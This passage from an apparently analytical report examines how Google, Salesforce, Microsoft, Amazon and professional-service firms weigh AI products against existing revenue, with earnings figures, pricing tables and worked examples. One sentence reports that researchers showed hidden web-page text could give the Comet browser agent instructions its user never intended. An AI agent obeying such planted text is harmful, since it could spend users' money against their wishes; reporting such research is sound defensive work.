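| Lost advertising | A rival might take the searches anyway, so Google would lose less by offering a chatbot | Google had refused even proposals that put few adverts at risk |
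| Reputation spillover | People grew used to chatbots' mistakes, and lateness became embarrassing too | Dean named this risk in December 2022 |
| Harm to users or society | People could get similar harmful answers from ChatGPT, so Google's chatbot would add less harm | Google's leaders reportedly overruled a risk assessment |
| Unready or costly product | Google learned that people would use an imperfect chatbot, and moved staff to finish its own | Bard still made factual errors when Google announced it |

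The speed of Google's response to ChatGPT is limited evidence, because the explanations do not predict clearly different delays. Google took ten weeks to announce Bard and several more to open it to users, and the product was still unreliable. Google therefore probably did not have a finished chatbot that it was withholding to protect its advertising revenue, since it could have released one within days. But the delay is consistent with Google having an unfinished chatbot that it had not tried very hard to finish.

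ChatGPT also could not have taken many searches from Google by the time Google declared its code red. If Google was acting to protect revenue, it was responding to losses it expected. It faced more immediate pressure from employees, journalists and investors, who were asking why it had fallen behind.

Google's decision to keep Bard separate from search is also ambiguous. It protected the results page, where the adverts were, but it also made people less likely to blame Google Search for Bard's mistakes. Google did not show AI answers to a general audience on the ordinary results page until 2024, as AI Overviews. Advertising may therefore have influenced where Google put its AI system more than whether it released a chatbot.

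On this evidence, concerns about reputation and an unfinished product best explain why Google had no public chatbot in November 2022. Google also had real safety concerns but compromised on them under pressure. Fear of losing advertising revenue is a plausible reason why Google did not treat finishing the chatbot as more urgent, but the evidence neither establishes this nor rules it out.

### One company and interested witnesses

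Nearly everyone who has described these events had something to gain from a particular version. Google's executives look better if they were protecting users, and in court they were also defending the company against a monopoly case. De Freitas and Shazeer left to start a company that looked more attractive if Google had been too timid. Google had fired Lemoine, and Awadallah was selling related technology. The government and the states wanted to persuade the court that competition would make Google more innovative.

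There are also fewer independent accounts than articles. Gizmodo, for instance, took its account of the December meeting from CNBC. Several of the most important claims, including the overruled risk assessment, come from unnamed employees or from documents that only reporters have seen.

The case is famous because ChatGPT succeeded. If it had failed, few people would have asked why Google kept LaMDA to itself, and Google's caution might have seemed wise. Other companies may have held back AI products to protect existing revenue, but nobody noticed because no rival released a successful version. Igami could simulate a disk drive industry without cannibalisation, but nobody can observe a Google with the same reputation and chatbot but no search adverts. The closest comparisons are Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Galactica, a science model that Meta released and quickly withdrew in November 2022,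 because both came from famous companies with little search advertising to lose.

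## What Google's accounts show about AI answers and search advertising

Google had no full public chatbot before ChatGPT, so nobody can measure how much advertising revenue it would have lost by releasing one earlier. There is more evidence about the AI answers Google has put into its search engine since 2024. Alphabet doesn't report revenue from these answers separately, but its executives have told investors how it compares with revenue from ordinary search. In October 2025 they said AI Overviews earned about as much as ordinary search. A year later they said AI Mode earned less, and Alphabet's shares had their worst day since the company went public.

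### AI Overviews and AI Mode

An AI Overview is a short answer, written by Google's AI model, that appears on the ordinary results page, usually above the links. Google decides which searches get one, and Rijo notes that users have no setting to turn them off. AI Mode is a separate page that works like a chatbot. Users choose to open it and can ask long questions and follow-ups.

Google released AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks, and Google began showing Overviews for fewer kinds of question. By October 2024, it had expanded them to more than 100 countries. The cutback followed embarrassing errors, not a loss of revenue, so it fits concern about reputation or quality better than fear of cannibalisation.

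Google began testing AI Mode in March 2025 and opened it to all US users that May. By October 2025 it was available in 40 languages and had more than 75 million daily users, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025).

Google started showing adverts inside AI Overviews in October 2024, at first to phone users in the United States. Adverts can also appear above or below the Overview. In October 2025, Google was still only testing adverts in AI Mode. A year later, Schindler announced that Google was expanding these adverts to more countries and adding adverts to longer conversations in the United States.

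| | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Ordinary results page | Separate page that the user opens |
| General US release | May 2024 | May 2025 |
| Reach in October 2025 | More than 2 billion users | More than 75 million users a day |
| Adverts | Above, below and inside the answer | Tests in October 2025, ten more countries in October 2026 |
| Earnings, according to Google | About the same as ordinary search (October 2025) | Lower than ordinary search (October 2026) |

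Google first showed AI Overviews mainly on searches for information, where it had least advertising to lose, then moved further into commercial searches during 2025. Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, tracked more than ten million search terms that year. Requests for information made up 91% of the terms that produced an Overview in January and 57% in October, while terms connected with buying something rose from about a tenth to about a third. Starting with requests for information is consistent with protecting advertising revenue, but those are also the searches that written answers suit best. The later expansion suggests Google was not protecting that revenue, since doing so would mean keeping Overviews away from the searches advertisers pay most for.

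### What AI answers do to clicks

Most studies of AI answers count clicks on ordinary links. Those clicks matter a great deal to the websites that lose visitors, but they earn Google nothing directly, so the studies are only indirect evidence about Google's revenue.

The best known study is the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). Pew examined browsing records that 900 American adults had agreed to share, which included almost 69,000 Google searches from March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary link on 8% of the pages with a summary and 15% of the pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of the pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

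The gap between 8% and 15% probably overstates the effect of the summaries, because Google does not show them at random. In Pew's sample, they appeared on about half of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types a single word is often looking for a particular website and will click its link regardless of what else is on the page.

Ahrefs, another search-marketing company, tried to allow for this in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 34.5%* (2025). It compared how often people clicked the top link for 300,000 search terms in March 2024, before the US release, and in March 2025, when half of the terms had an Overview. Click rates fell in both halves, but the rate for terms with an Overview was 34.5% lower than it would have been if it had followed the trend in the other half. This is a better comparison than Pew's, though the terms Google chose for Overviews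 may have been losing clicks faster anyway. Semrush, however, compared the same terms before and after they gained an Overview and found that the share of searches ending without a click fell by about two percentage points.

A 2025 study by Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, also looked at adverts, using 3,119 informational search terms from 42 organisations. Between June 2024 and September 2025, the share of people who clicked an advert on pages with an Overview fell from 19.7% to 6.3%, but Alphabet's total number of paid clicks rose 7% in the third quarter of 2025. These figures can both be right because informational questions carry few adverts, so a steep fall there has little effect on the total, and because the terms that produced an Overview in 2025 differed from those in 2024.

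Google disputes much of this research. A spokesperson called Pew's method flawed and its searches unrepresentative. Elizabeth Reid wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from Google to websites had stayed "relatively stable" over the year, but she published no figures that would let outsiders check the claim.

### Google's claim that AI Overviews earned the same

On the October 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked Schindler how clicks and prices had changed in the new AI formats. He replied that for AI Overviews, counting the adverts around and inside the answer, "we see the monetization at approximately the same rate". He had made the same claim on earlier calls. He declined to give details about AI Mode because advert tests there had not gone far enough.

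If the claim is true, AI Overviews did not cannibalise search advertising much. But Schindler was describing an overall rate, and the rate could differ widely between kinds of question. Overviews might earn less than the old results page on searches for insurance, for example, and more on searches that used to attract no adverts. On the same call, he suggested that AI could help Google earn more from questions that had never earned much. One of the analysts estimated that about 20% of Google's searches were commercial, which would leave many such questions.

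In his September 2025 ruling on remedies in the search antitrust case, Judge Mehta found that AI Overviews had raised the number of Google searches by 1.5% to 2%. Google had said publicly that in its biggest markets, use had grown by more than 10% for the kinds of question that show Overviews. The two figures are compatible because Google's covers only some searches. If those make up 18% of all searches, as in Pew's sample, a 10% rise among them adds 1.8% to the total.

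A 2% increase in searches, with revenue per search unchanged, would have added about $4.5 billion to Google's revenue in 2025. A 2% fall in revenue per search would have cancelled that gain, and an executive could fairly describe such a fall as leaving revenue per search approximately the same. The published figures therefore rule out heavy losses from AI Overviews, but they don't show whether Google gained or lost a little.

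### The remedies ruling on AI and search

At the original trial in 2023, no witness called generative AI a near-term threat to search. In the remedies ruling, Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case". He found that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have looked for with a search engine, but that chatbots had not yet replaced search engines.

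Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both companies had reasons to slant this evidence. Google pays Apple for its position in Safari, and Apple wanted the court to let the payments continue, which was easier to justify if Google faced strong new competition. Google had the same interest in court, but its investors wanted to hear that people weren't leaving.

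Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban its payments for default placement, partly because of new competition from AI. But he banned exclusive distribution contracts for search and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. The ban makes it harder for Google to lock rivals out of phones and browsers, so it should increase the share of searches that Google would lose by delaying AI answers.

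### The third quarter of 2026

On 28 October 2026, Alphabet reported Search revenue of $63.35 billion for the third quarter, 12% more than a year earlier. Pichai had reported growth of 17% in the second quarter, and Southern (2026) noted in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that growth had slowed for two quarters in a row. But Pichai said that queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

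An analyst asked on the earnings call why faster growth in queries was not producing faster growth in revenue. *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Schindler's reply that "the strong growth in AI Mode queries had an impact" because AI Mode was earning less. Schindler added that he expected its earnings to improve.

Taken literally, Schindler's remark means that AI Mode cannibalised some of Google's search revenue. Any new AI Mode query that earns money adds to revenue, so AI Mode can slow revenue growth only if some of its queries replaced ordinary searches that would have earned more. But Schindler was answering a question about why revenue had not kept up with queries. He may have meant only that many of the extra queries earned little, which would not have reduced Google's existing revenue.

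Schindler called exchange rates, rather than AI Mode, the largest single reason for the slowdown since the second quarter. He also mentioned retailers in Asia, who advertised less after the European Union ended a customs exemption for cheap parcels, and media companies, whose spending settled down after the football World Cup. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, said the comparison was also becoming harder because search revenue growth had sped up in late 2025.

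These statements imply a very rough upper limit on how much AI Mode contributed to the slowdown. Growth slowed by 5 percentage points, which is about $2.8 billion of quarterly revenue. If exchange rates slowed growth more than AI Mode did, AI Mode accounted for less than half of that, or under $1.4 billion. This limit assumes that nothing was raising growth at the same time, but the increase in queries presumably was, so AI Mode's effect could have been larger. The limit also covers only the change since the second quarter, so it excludes any revenue AI Mode had already displaced.

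| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search revenue | $56.6 billion | $63.35 billion |
| Growth over the year before | 15% | 12% |
| Growth in paid clicks | 7% | 8% |
| Growth in price per click | 7% | 4% |
| Capital spending | $24 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $24.5 billion | −$9.1 billion |

Paid clicks were growing slightly faster than a year earlier, and the price per click was rising more slowly. Within 2026, however, paid clicks grew 11% over the first nine months but only 8% in the third quarter, according to Rijo's reading of Alphabet's quarterly filing, so they must have grown 12% or 13% in the first half. The price per click rose 4% in both the nine months and the third quarter, so the recent slowdown was in the number of clicks.

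This is hard to reconcile with Schindler's emphasis on exchange rates, which change the dollar value of a foreign click but not the number of clicks. Both could be true if prices in local currencies rose and hid the exchange-rate effect. The Asian retailers could have contributed if they had mostly been buying cheap clicks, since their departure would reduce the number of clicks and raise the average price.

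Growth in queries sped up while growth in paid clicks slowed, so adverts clicked per query were either falling or growing more slowly than before. This would happen if AI answers were cannibalising search advertising, but also if AI Mode attracted many new questions that no advertiser wants. Ehsan reports that Schindler argued many AI Mode queries come early in a person's research, well before a purchase. Advertisers may pay little for such questions in any format.

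### What an estimate would need

An AI product's effect on revenue depends largely on where its queries come from. Suppose a search engine earns 5 cents on each of 100 queries, or $5 in total. If ten of those queries move to an AI product that earns half as much per query, the other 90 still earn $4.50 and the ten earn 25 cents, for a total of $4.75. Revenue per query falls 5%, which is the share of queries that moved (10%) multiplied by the loss on each (50%).

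Suppose the AI product also attracts ten entirely new queries at 2.5 cents each. These add 25 cents, which brings the company's revenue back to $5. Half of the AI product's 20 queries came from ordinary search, which is the break-even share when the new product earns half as much per query. But the company now has 110 queries, so its revenue per query has fallen 9%, more than before, even though it has lost no money. A fall in revenue per query is therefore poor evidence of cannibalisation. Google could truthfully report that AI Mode earns less per query than ordinary search even if AI Mode were increasing its total revenue.

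To find out which, an outsider would need several figures that Alphabet does not publish:

- the share of all queries that go to AI Mode
- AI Mode's revenue per query, compared with ordinary search on the same kinds of question
- the share of AI Mode queries that would otherwise have been ordinary Google searches
- the share that would have gone to a rival's chatbot if Google had offered nothing similar
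- the number of ordinary searches that one AI Mode query replaces
- the computing cost of each kind of answer.

The number of searches that each AI query replaces deserves more attention. Pichai said that AI Mode queries are on average three times as long as ordinary ones, and a long question may replace several short searches. If one AI Mode query replaces three ordinary searches that each earn 5 cents, it has to earn 15 cents to match them. But a person who asks AI Mode a question and four follow-ups may make five queries in place of one search. Each query would look unprofitable even if the whole conversation earned more than the search.

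Google could measure the diversion share by removing AI Mode for a random group of users and counting how many more ordinary searches they made and adverts they clicked. It runs experiments on small groups of users all the time, so it may well have the answer. Users who moved to ChatGPT would be harder to count, because Google would see only that they had stopped searching.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

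The day after the results, Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% to $283.82, a loss of around $480 billion in market value. About four in five companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, according to the Associated Press's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), so the wider market does not explain the fall.

Fear that AI would cannibalise search was clearly part of the reason Alphabet's shares fell. Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, quotes David Wagner, a fund manager, who said investors needed search growth to speed up in a market worried about AI "cannibalizing the franchise". Search revenue was $1.5 billion below what analysts had expected. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*, reports that Bank of America was valuing the search business at about 10 times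 its earnings, compared with 18.7 times for the S&P 500. A valuation that low means investors did not expect search to keep growing at 12%.

The same results also showed that Alphabet's capital spending had more than doubled in a year to $51.4 billion, mostly because of its investment in AI, while its operations generated only about $42 billion in cash. EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026) points out that free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was negative for the second quarter in a row. Ashkenazi said that spending would rise significantly again in 2027. Some investors might have tolerated slower search growth or heavy spending alone, but Alphabet relies on search profits to fund the spending.

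Net income also fell, by 24%, but that had little to do with search. Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in other companies, after a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. Its operating income rose 30%.

No one can calculate how much of the $480 billion came from each of these causes. A share price also reflects what investors expect over many years, and investors knew no more about AI Mode's diversion share than anyone else. In Marketplace's *Why did Alphabet stock plummet today?* (2026), Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, said the fall was an overreaction because Google has usually found ways to earn money from new features.

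The fall may affect Google's later decisions whether or not investors were right. Its executives saw the shares lose an eighth of their value after a remark about AI Mode's earnings, which gives them a new reason to be careful about moving more searches to AI Mode.

### Why Google kept widening AI Mode

Google spent more than a year expanding access to AI Mode while the product earned less than ordinary search. When AI Mode reached 75 million daily users in October 2025, Google was still only testing adverts in it. A company mainly concerned with protecting the current quarter's advertising revenue would have perfected the adverts before giving people access.

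Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told Marketplace that Google was cannibalising its own product, but "they have to because if they don't, somebody else will". Under the release rule, this means a rival would take most of the diverted searches anyway, so Google gives up little by offering AI Mode itself. ChatGPT now carries adverts too, so advertisers can follow the searches that leave Google. Shah also said that people who rely on AI Overviews aren't clicking on adverts, which is hard to reconcile with an 8% rise in paid clicks.

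The release would also make sense if most AI Mode queries were new, or if Google expected adverts in AI Mode to eventually earn as much as those in ordinary search. Google's behaviour fits all of these explanations, but they differ on what it would have done without competition. If it was responding to competitors, it would probably have moved more slowly without ChatGPT. But it would have had a reason to release AI Mode even as a monopolist if the product mostly adds new queries. Pichai supported this last explanation in October 2025, when he said that AI Mode was already increasing the total number of searches. However, he didn't say by how much, and an executive would be reluctant to tell investors that the company had no choice.

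Adding adverts to AI Mode raises its earnings per query, which makes further expansion cheaper for Google. Google introduced these adverts in ten more countries in the week it reported its results. The order of events suggests that Google was willing to accept lower revenue for a time but not indefinitely. We can't tell from this whether adverts determined how quickly AI Mode spread, because Google opened it in dozens of languages long before it sold adverts there.

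Fear of lost revenue may have had more influence on where Google put AI Mode. AI Overviews, which earn about the same as ordinary search, are on the page that everyone sees. AI Mode, which earns less, is mostly behind a button. In September 2025 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, posted that AI Mode would become the default search experience, but two days later he said he hadn't meant that it would replace the main search page. Keeping AI Mode mostly behind a button fits the release rule for a product that earns less than another. But AI Mode is probably also slower and more expensive to run, and many people searching for a website or a phone number don't want a conversation, which could also explain the placement. Google has also been making the two products less separate, with a test from December 2025 that let phone users go straight from an Overview into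 AI Mode.

Len Raleigh, an X user, reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared after the share fall, but his report doesn't show that Google removed it for everyone, which would have been a striking reversal. He saw it missing in a private browsing window, called it a test and still had AI Mode on other machines. Search Engine Roundtable, which first reported his post, could not reproduce what he saw. Other outlets repeated the story with less caution, and one linked it to the fall in the shares, although Google had not commented.

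Google has been moving, adding and testing buttons for AI Mode since at least June 2025, so an observant user could find a changed button on almost any date. Raleigh's post attracted attention because of its timing. A lasting fall in the number of countries, languages or users with access to AI Mode would be a better sign of retreat. Google was still expanding its adverts in the week of Raleigh's post.

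## How software and service companies price and restrict AI agents

Business software companies charge their customers directly, and some publish their prices, so their attempts to replace revenue that an AI product may take away are easier to see than Google's. Since 2024, Salesforce has repeatedly added new ways of charging for its AI agents. It also limited outside AI tools' access to some of its data, then began charging for that access.

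### What an agent has to earn

Suppose a customer buys seat licences for 100 support staff at $100 each a month, or $10,000 a month. If the vendor's AI agent does enough work to reduce the staff the customer needs to 60, the vendor loses $4,000 a month. If the vendor charges $2 for each conversation the agent handles, the agent must handle 2,000 a month to replace that revenue, not counting the agent's computing costs.

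That is only 50 conversations for each of the 40 people it replaced. If each of them had handled 400 a month, the agent would handle 16,000 conversations and bring in $32,000. The vendor can earn so much more because the customer compares the agent's price with wages, which are far higher than the licence fees were. Keeping the price up is difficult, however. At 25 cents a conversation, the agent only replaces the lost $4,000, and at 10 cents the vendor is worse off than before. A rival with no seats to lose can profitably charge 10 cents if that covers its computing costs. If the rival's agent would eliminate the same 40 seats anyway, the vendor gains nothing by withholding its own.

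Some customers seem to need fewer seats. In TechRadar's *The three forces reshaping the future of enterprise SaaS*, two managers at the IT services company NTT DATA write that agents in some IT support projects resolve so many requests that far fewer people need to use the software. They give no figures, and their company has an interest in selling such projects.

### Salesforce's prices since 2024

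Salesforce launched Agentforce in late 2024 at $2 per conversation. Mansfield, who writes about negotiating software contracts, reports that customers had "sticker shock" and questioned what counted as a conversation. In May 2025, Salesforce introduced Flex Credits, which cost $500 per 100,000 (Salesforce, 2025). A standard action, such as updating a customer's record, uses 20 credits, which cost 10 cents. Customers could still choose to pay $2 per conversation.

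Salesforce justified the change by saying that people pay lawyers more per hour than teenagers who mow lawns. A conversation that takes five actions now costs 50 cents, so the vendor in the example would need 8,000 conversations instead of 2,000 to recover its $4,000. A company trying mainly to replace lost seat revenue would be unlikely to choose this pricing, so customers' complaints explain the change better. Charging by action may also follow computing costs more closely. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists 40 credits for a standard action by Slackbot, the assistant in its Slack messaging service, and 200 for an advanced one, or 20 cents and $1 at the list price.

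At the same time, Salesforce introduced an agreement that lets customers move spending between user licences and credits, according to Techzine. A customer that no longer needed 40 licences could spend the $4,000 they had cost on 800,000 credits, enough for 40,000 actions. Salesforce would lose the licences but keep the money. The agreement also suggests that by the spring of 2025 Salesforce expected some customers to want fewer licences.

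Other charges still depend on the number of users. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists a $5 monthly user licence that also requires credits, flat-fee access at $125 a user, and complete editions from $550 a user. The $550 editions include 2.5 million credits a year, which would cost $12,500 separately. That allowance covers the whole organisation, so customers are mostly paying for seats, and one with 5,000 users gets no more credits than one with 50.

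Flat fees suit customers who want predictable bills, and they can quickly replace the revenue from lost seats. In the example, the vendor recovers its $4,000 if 32 of the remaining 60 users take the $125 plan. However, the vendor then depends even more on headcount, because it loses $225 a month instead of $100 when one of those 32 users leaves.

In 2026 Salesforce began experimenting with charging for results. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* uses the company as an example of how complicated the move away from subscriptions may be. According to Le Fil IA's *Comment Salesforce revoit sa facturation de l'IA* (2026), an automated summary of that article, customers can negotiate contracts based on the extra sales an agent produces or its savings in customer service. If the 40 support staff in the example cost $4,000 a month each, the customer saves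 $160,000 a month in wages. A 10% share would give the vendor $16,000, four times the licence revenue it lost. Such a contract gives the vendor a reason to remove seats, though the two sides may argue about how much the agent saved.

| Way of charging | List price | Needed to replace $4,000 of seat revenue | Likeliest purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per conversation | $2 | 2,000 conversations | Earn revenue that doesn't depend on seats |
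| Per action | 10 cents | 40,000 actions | Answer customers' complaints and follow costs |
| Licences exchanged for credits | As above | The customer moves the $4,000 itself | Keep the customer's total spending |
| Flat fee per user | $125 a month | 32 of the remaining 60 users | Keep revenue tied to seats, with predictable bills |
| Share of results | Negotiated | Depends on the contract | Earn more when the agent replaces more work |

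The CODEW's *Enterprise Software Watch* (2026) concluded from Salesforce's investor day in September that the company was "no longer defending the CRM seat", meaning the per-user charge for its customer relationship management software. But it also reports that Salesforce introduced a plan there at $550 per user per month. Frontier is probably more accurate in arguing that AI pricing is moving beyond per-user charges without simply replacing them. Salesforce appears unsure which type of charge will last and is offering customers nearly all of them.

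Microsoft has kept closer to per-seat pricing. Since November 2023 it has charged large companies $30 per user per month, on top of the ordinary licence, for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside its office programs. It charges by use for agents that companies build with its Copilot Studio tool, at $200 for 25,000 credits a month. In 2026 it began selling a $99 bundle that combines Copilot with its office and security software. Copilot mostly helps a licensed employee write and search, so by itself it puts few seats at risk. But if agents removed 40 of a customer's 100 seats, selling Copilot to the other 60 would bring in only $1,800 a month, less than half of the $4,000 in the example.

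### Charging other companies' agents

A vendor loses even more if the customer replaces staff with another company's agent, because it loses the seats and the other company collects the agent's fees. But the outside agent still needs the customer's records, and the vendor controls how it gets them.

In mid-2025 Salesforce began allowing outside applications only temporary access to Slack data, according to AIM Research's *Salesforce’s Agentic AI Ambition Meets Data Access Backlash*. This restricted tools such as the search engine for company documents made by Glean, a start-up. Glean warned customers that the change "locks your data within Slack", and the investor Bill Gurley urged companies to leave vendors that keep data closed.

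Salesforce presented the limits as a way to protect customers' data, and there is a good case for that. Slack messages contain much confidential material, and an outside copy gives thieves another target and may still include messages the customer has since deleted. Salesforce also requires outside agents to identify themselves, use their own credentials and take no more data than they need. But search companies normally keep a stored index of what they search, so a ban on lasting copies also weakens competitors to Salesforce's own search and AI tools.

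Salesforce then gave outside AI models access to Slack through a connection it could control. The Letter Two's *Salesforce Brings Slack and Agentforce Into Claude to Let AI Work* (2026) describes a Slack server, announced in October 2025, that lets these models search conversations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to other software. A live connection avoids some of the risks of copying data, but it also lets Salesforce count requests and charge for them if it chooses. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that Glean agreed to register its application with Salesforce's partner programme to regain access, which meant accepting the fees. It adds that some partners, such as Copado and Gearset, consider the cost worthwhile because the programme helps them reach large customers.

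During 2026 Salesforce gave its strongest potential rivals access to its products, which a company determined to keep outside agents away from its customers would not have done. Anthropic launched an AI teammate, Claude Tag, inside Salesforce's Slack. Constantin (2026) reported in *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* that some employees worried it competed with Slackbot and Agentforce. In August Salesforce (2026) announced a partnership that lets sales staff update their records from within Claude, with 37 ready-made skills, and in December it released a similar connection for ChatGPT.

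In May 2026, however, Miguel Milano, then Salesforce's chief revenue officer, told analysts that the company would look for "a fair way to monetize those new interactions", according to an article on longform.social. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported in October that Salesforce planned to make customers register outside agents, as a step towards charging for each use. By early December the company had divided agents into two groups, those of business users and those of the enterprise as a whole. The enterprise agents are more autonomous and use up paid credits when they go through Salesforce's MCP server, according to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026).

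Lost seat revenue fits Salesforce's new rule better than security or computing costs do. An agent that helps an employee usually works for someone whose seat is already paid for, whereas an agent that works alone may not be tied to any paid seat. Security can explain why Salesforce wants to know which agents are connecting, but not why it charges a fee for each use. Costs explain some of the fee, since an autonomous agent may send far more requests than a person. But the largest computing cost is probably the AI model itself, and Semafor's *Software and data firms rush to meet customers inside the chatbot* notes that customers who use an outside chatbot already pay for that.

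Semafor reports that Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, gave Claude and ChatGPT users free access to its job database in August 2026. Upwork earns money when a client hires someone, so an agent that brings in business costs it no licence revenue. By contrast, ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT support and other internal work, announced in May that it would meter outside agents and charge for each operation, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play*. This is a small sample, but the companies' pricing roughly matches what the revenue explanation predicts.

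Customers may limit how high such fees can go. According to The Information's *How Salesforce’s Claude ‘Tax’ Backfired With Customers*, some customers' representatives asked why they should pay both Anthropic and Salesforce. A high enough fee would also make it worth moving the records to another vendor, though that is slow and expensive for a large company.

### Amazon and Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search start-up, in federal court in San Francisco. The case concerns the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can sign in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon accused Perplexity of entering customers' accounts without Amazon's authorisation and disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. It said this put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse. Perplexity replied that the agent acts with the user's permission and should have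 the same access as the user. It accused Amazon of wanting to keep people looking at adverts.

Both explanations are plausible. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, showed that hidden text on a web page could give Comet instructions its user never intended, a serious risk in a program that can spend money. But Amazon also earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent looking for the cheapest suitable product has little reason to consider sponsored listings. Amazon evidently doesn't consider shopping agents unsafe in themselves, because its own Buy for Me feature purchases goods from other companies' websites. If Amazon refused even an agent that identified itself and passed a security review, the security explanation would look weak.

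In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction blocking Comet's access to Amazon accounts, and an appeals court suspended the injunction later that month. Neither order decided the case. A court can also find that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission without deciding why Amazon refused it, which is the economic question.

### Work billed by the hour or by headcount

Outsourcing companies face the same problem as software companies that charge per seat, but they stand to lose much more revenue. Suppose an outsourcer supplies 100 programmers at $5,000 a month each, and AI lets 70 of them do the same work. If the contract pays by headcount, removing the other 30 cuts monthly revenue from $500,000 to $350,000, so the outsourcer has a reason to keep them on the project. If the contract has a fixed price, the outsourcer can stop paying the other 30 and still collect $500,000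 a month, at least until the customer asks for a lower price at renewal.

Customers have begun to ask for lower fees because of AI. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that KPMG International had pressed its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI. The fee fell from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, a cut of 14%. One negotiation can't show how common such cuts are, and buyers have always asked for discounts. Still, KPMG sells audits itself, so it knew better than most customers how much work AI might save, and its own clients could now make the same argument.

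A law firm that charges $300 an hour and uses an AI tool to cut a ten-hour job to four hours would have to raise its rate to $750, or agree a fixed price, to earn as much. A firm that doesn't adopt the tool can keep billing for ten hours only while clients can't find a firm that has. New firms have no existing revenue to lose. In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts and charges as little as £2 for a letter requesting payment. Few established firms have much to lose from a £2 letter, though, because pursuing small debts at an hourly rate was seldom worthwhile. They would have to give up much more revenue to match a cheap AI service for company mergers.

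### The $234 billion forecast and Salesforce's results

Davison (2026) reports in *AI threatens $234bn in enterprise application software spend* that Gartner, a technology research company, estimates AI agents put up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk between 2026 and 2030. Gartner reasons that agents work across several systems at once, so fewer people need to open each application. It estimates that roughly 20% of spending on subscription business applications will be at risk by 2030. The $234 billion is more likely a total for several years than for one, because if it were a fifth of a single year's spending, the market would be worth about $1.2 trillion, some 25 times Salesforce's annual revenue.

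The forecast also counts all exposed spending, including money that established vendors may keep. If customers moved spending from Salesforce's seat licences to its agents, that spending would count as exposed even if Salesforce lost no revenue. George Brocklehurst of Gartner expects established vendors to cannibalise some of the old market themselves and new entrants to take the rest. Gartner sells advice to companies worried about such changes, which gives it some incentive to publish a high estimate.

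Software executives have a strong interest in describing AI's threat to their revenue as small. In December 2025, Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, called it a "false narrative" that AI models endangered the company's core business, according to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*. *‘It’s going to make software so much better’* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected talk of a "SaaSpocalypse", the collapse of subscription software. When Salesforce published its next results in December, Benioff called the seats that customers buy for their employees "durable", according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026).

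Salesforce's revenue for the quarter ending in October 2026 rose 13% to $11.63 billion. Of that total, $470 million came from Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce bought in November 2025 (Xinhua, *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income*, 2026). Without Informatica, revenue grew by 8% or 9%, about the same as the 9% reported a year earlier (Salesforce, 2025). AI agents had therefore neither reduced the company's total revenue nor noticeably sped up its growth. The number of seats may still have fallen, though, with price rises and sales of agents making up for the lost revenue.

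Salesforce's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading when it forecast growth of 8% to 10% for the next quarter. Some of the slowdown is because Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the quarter used for comparison, so the acquisition will add less to growth. But analysts had presumably allowed for this, and the forecast was still below what they expected.

Benioff also said that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts "across all segments". Customers may be confident that they will still need the software in several years, or Salesforce may have given them better terms for a longer commitment before they worked out how many seats they could do without. Either way, a customer that has just signed for three years usually can't cancel 40 seats when an agent makes them unnecessary. Its spending will look stable until the contract ends, so healthy revenue in 2026 is weak evidence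 against a forecast for 2030.

Salesforce's purchases suggest that it takes the threat more seriously than Benioff's remarks imply. In the same quarter it completed a $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a customer service start-up, and soon afterwards it agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which automates customer service. Both companies' products could reduce the number of support staff who need Salesforce licences. Salesforce already had an agent for that work, but an incumbent that is unsure of winning with its own product can buy a newcomer's, as one would expect from Salant's argument about patents.

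## How AI developers protect their own revenue

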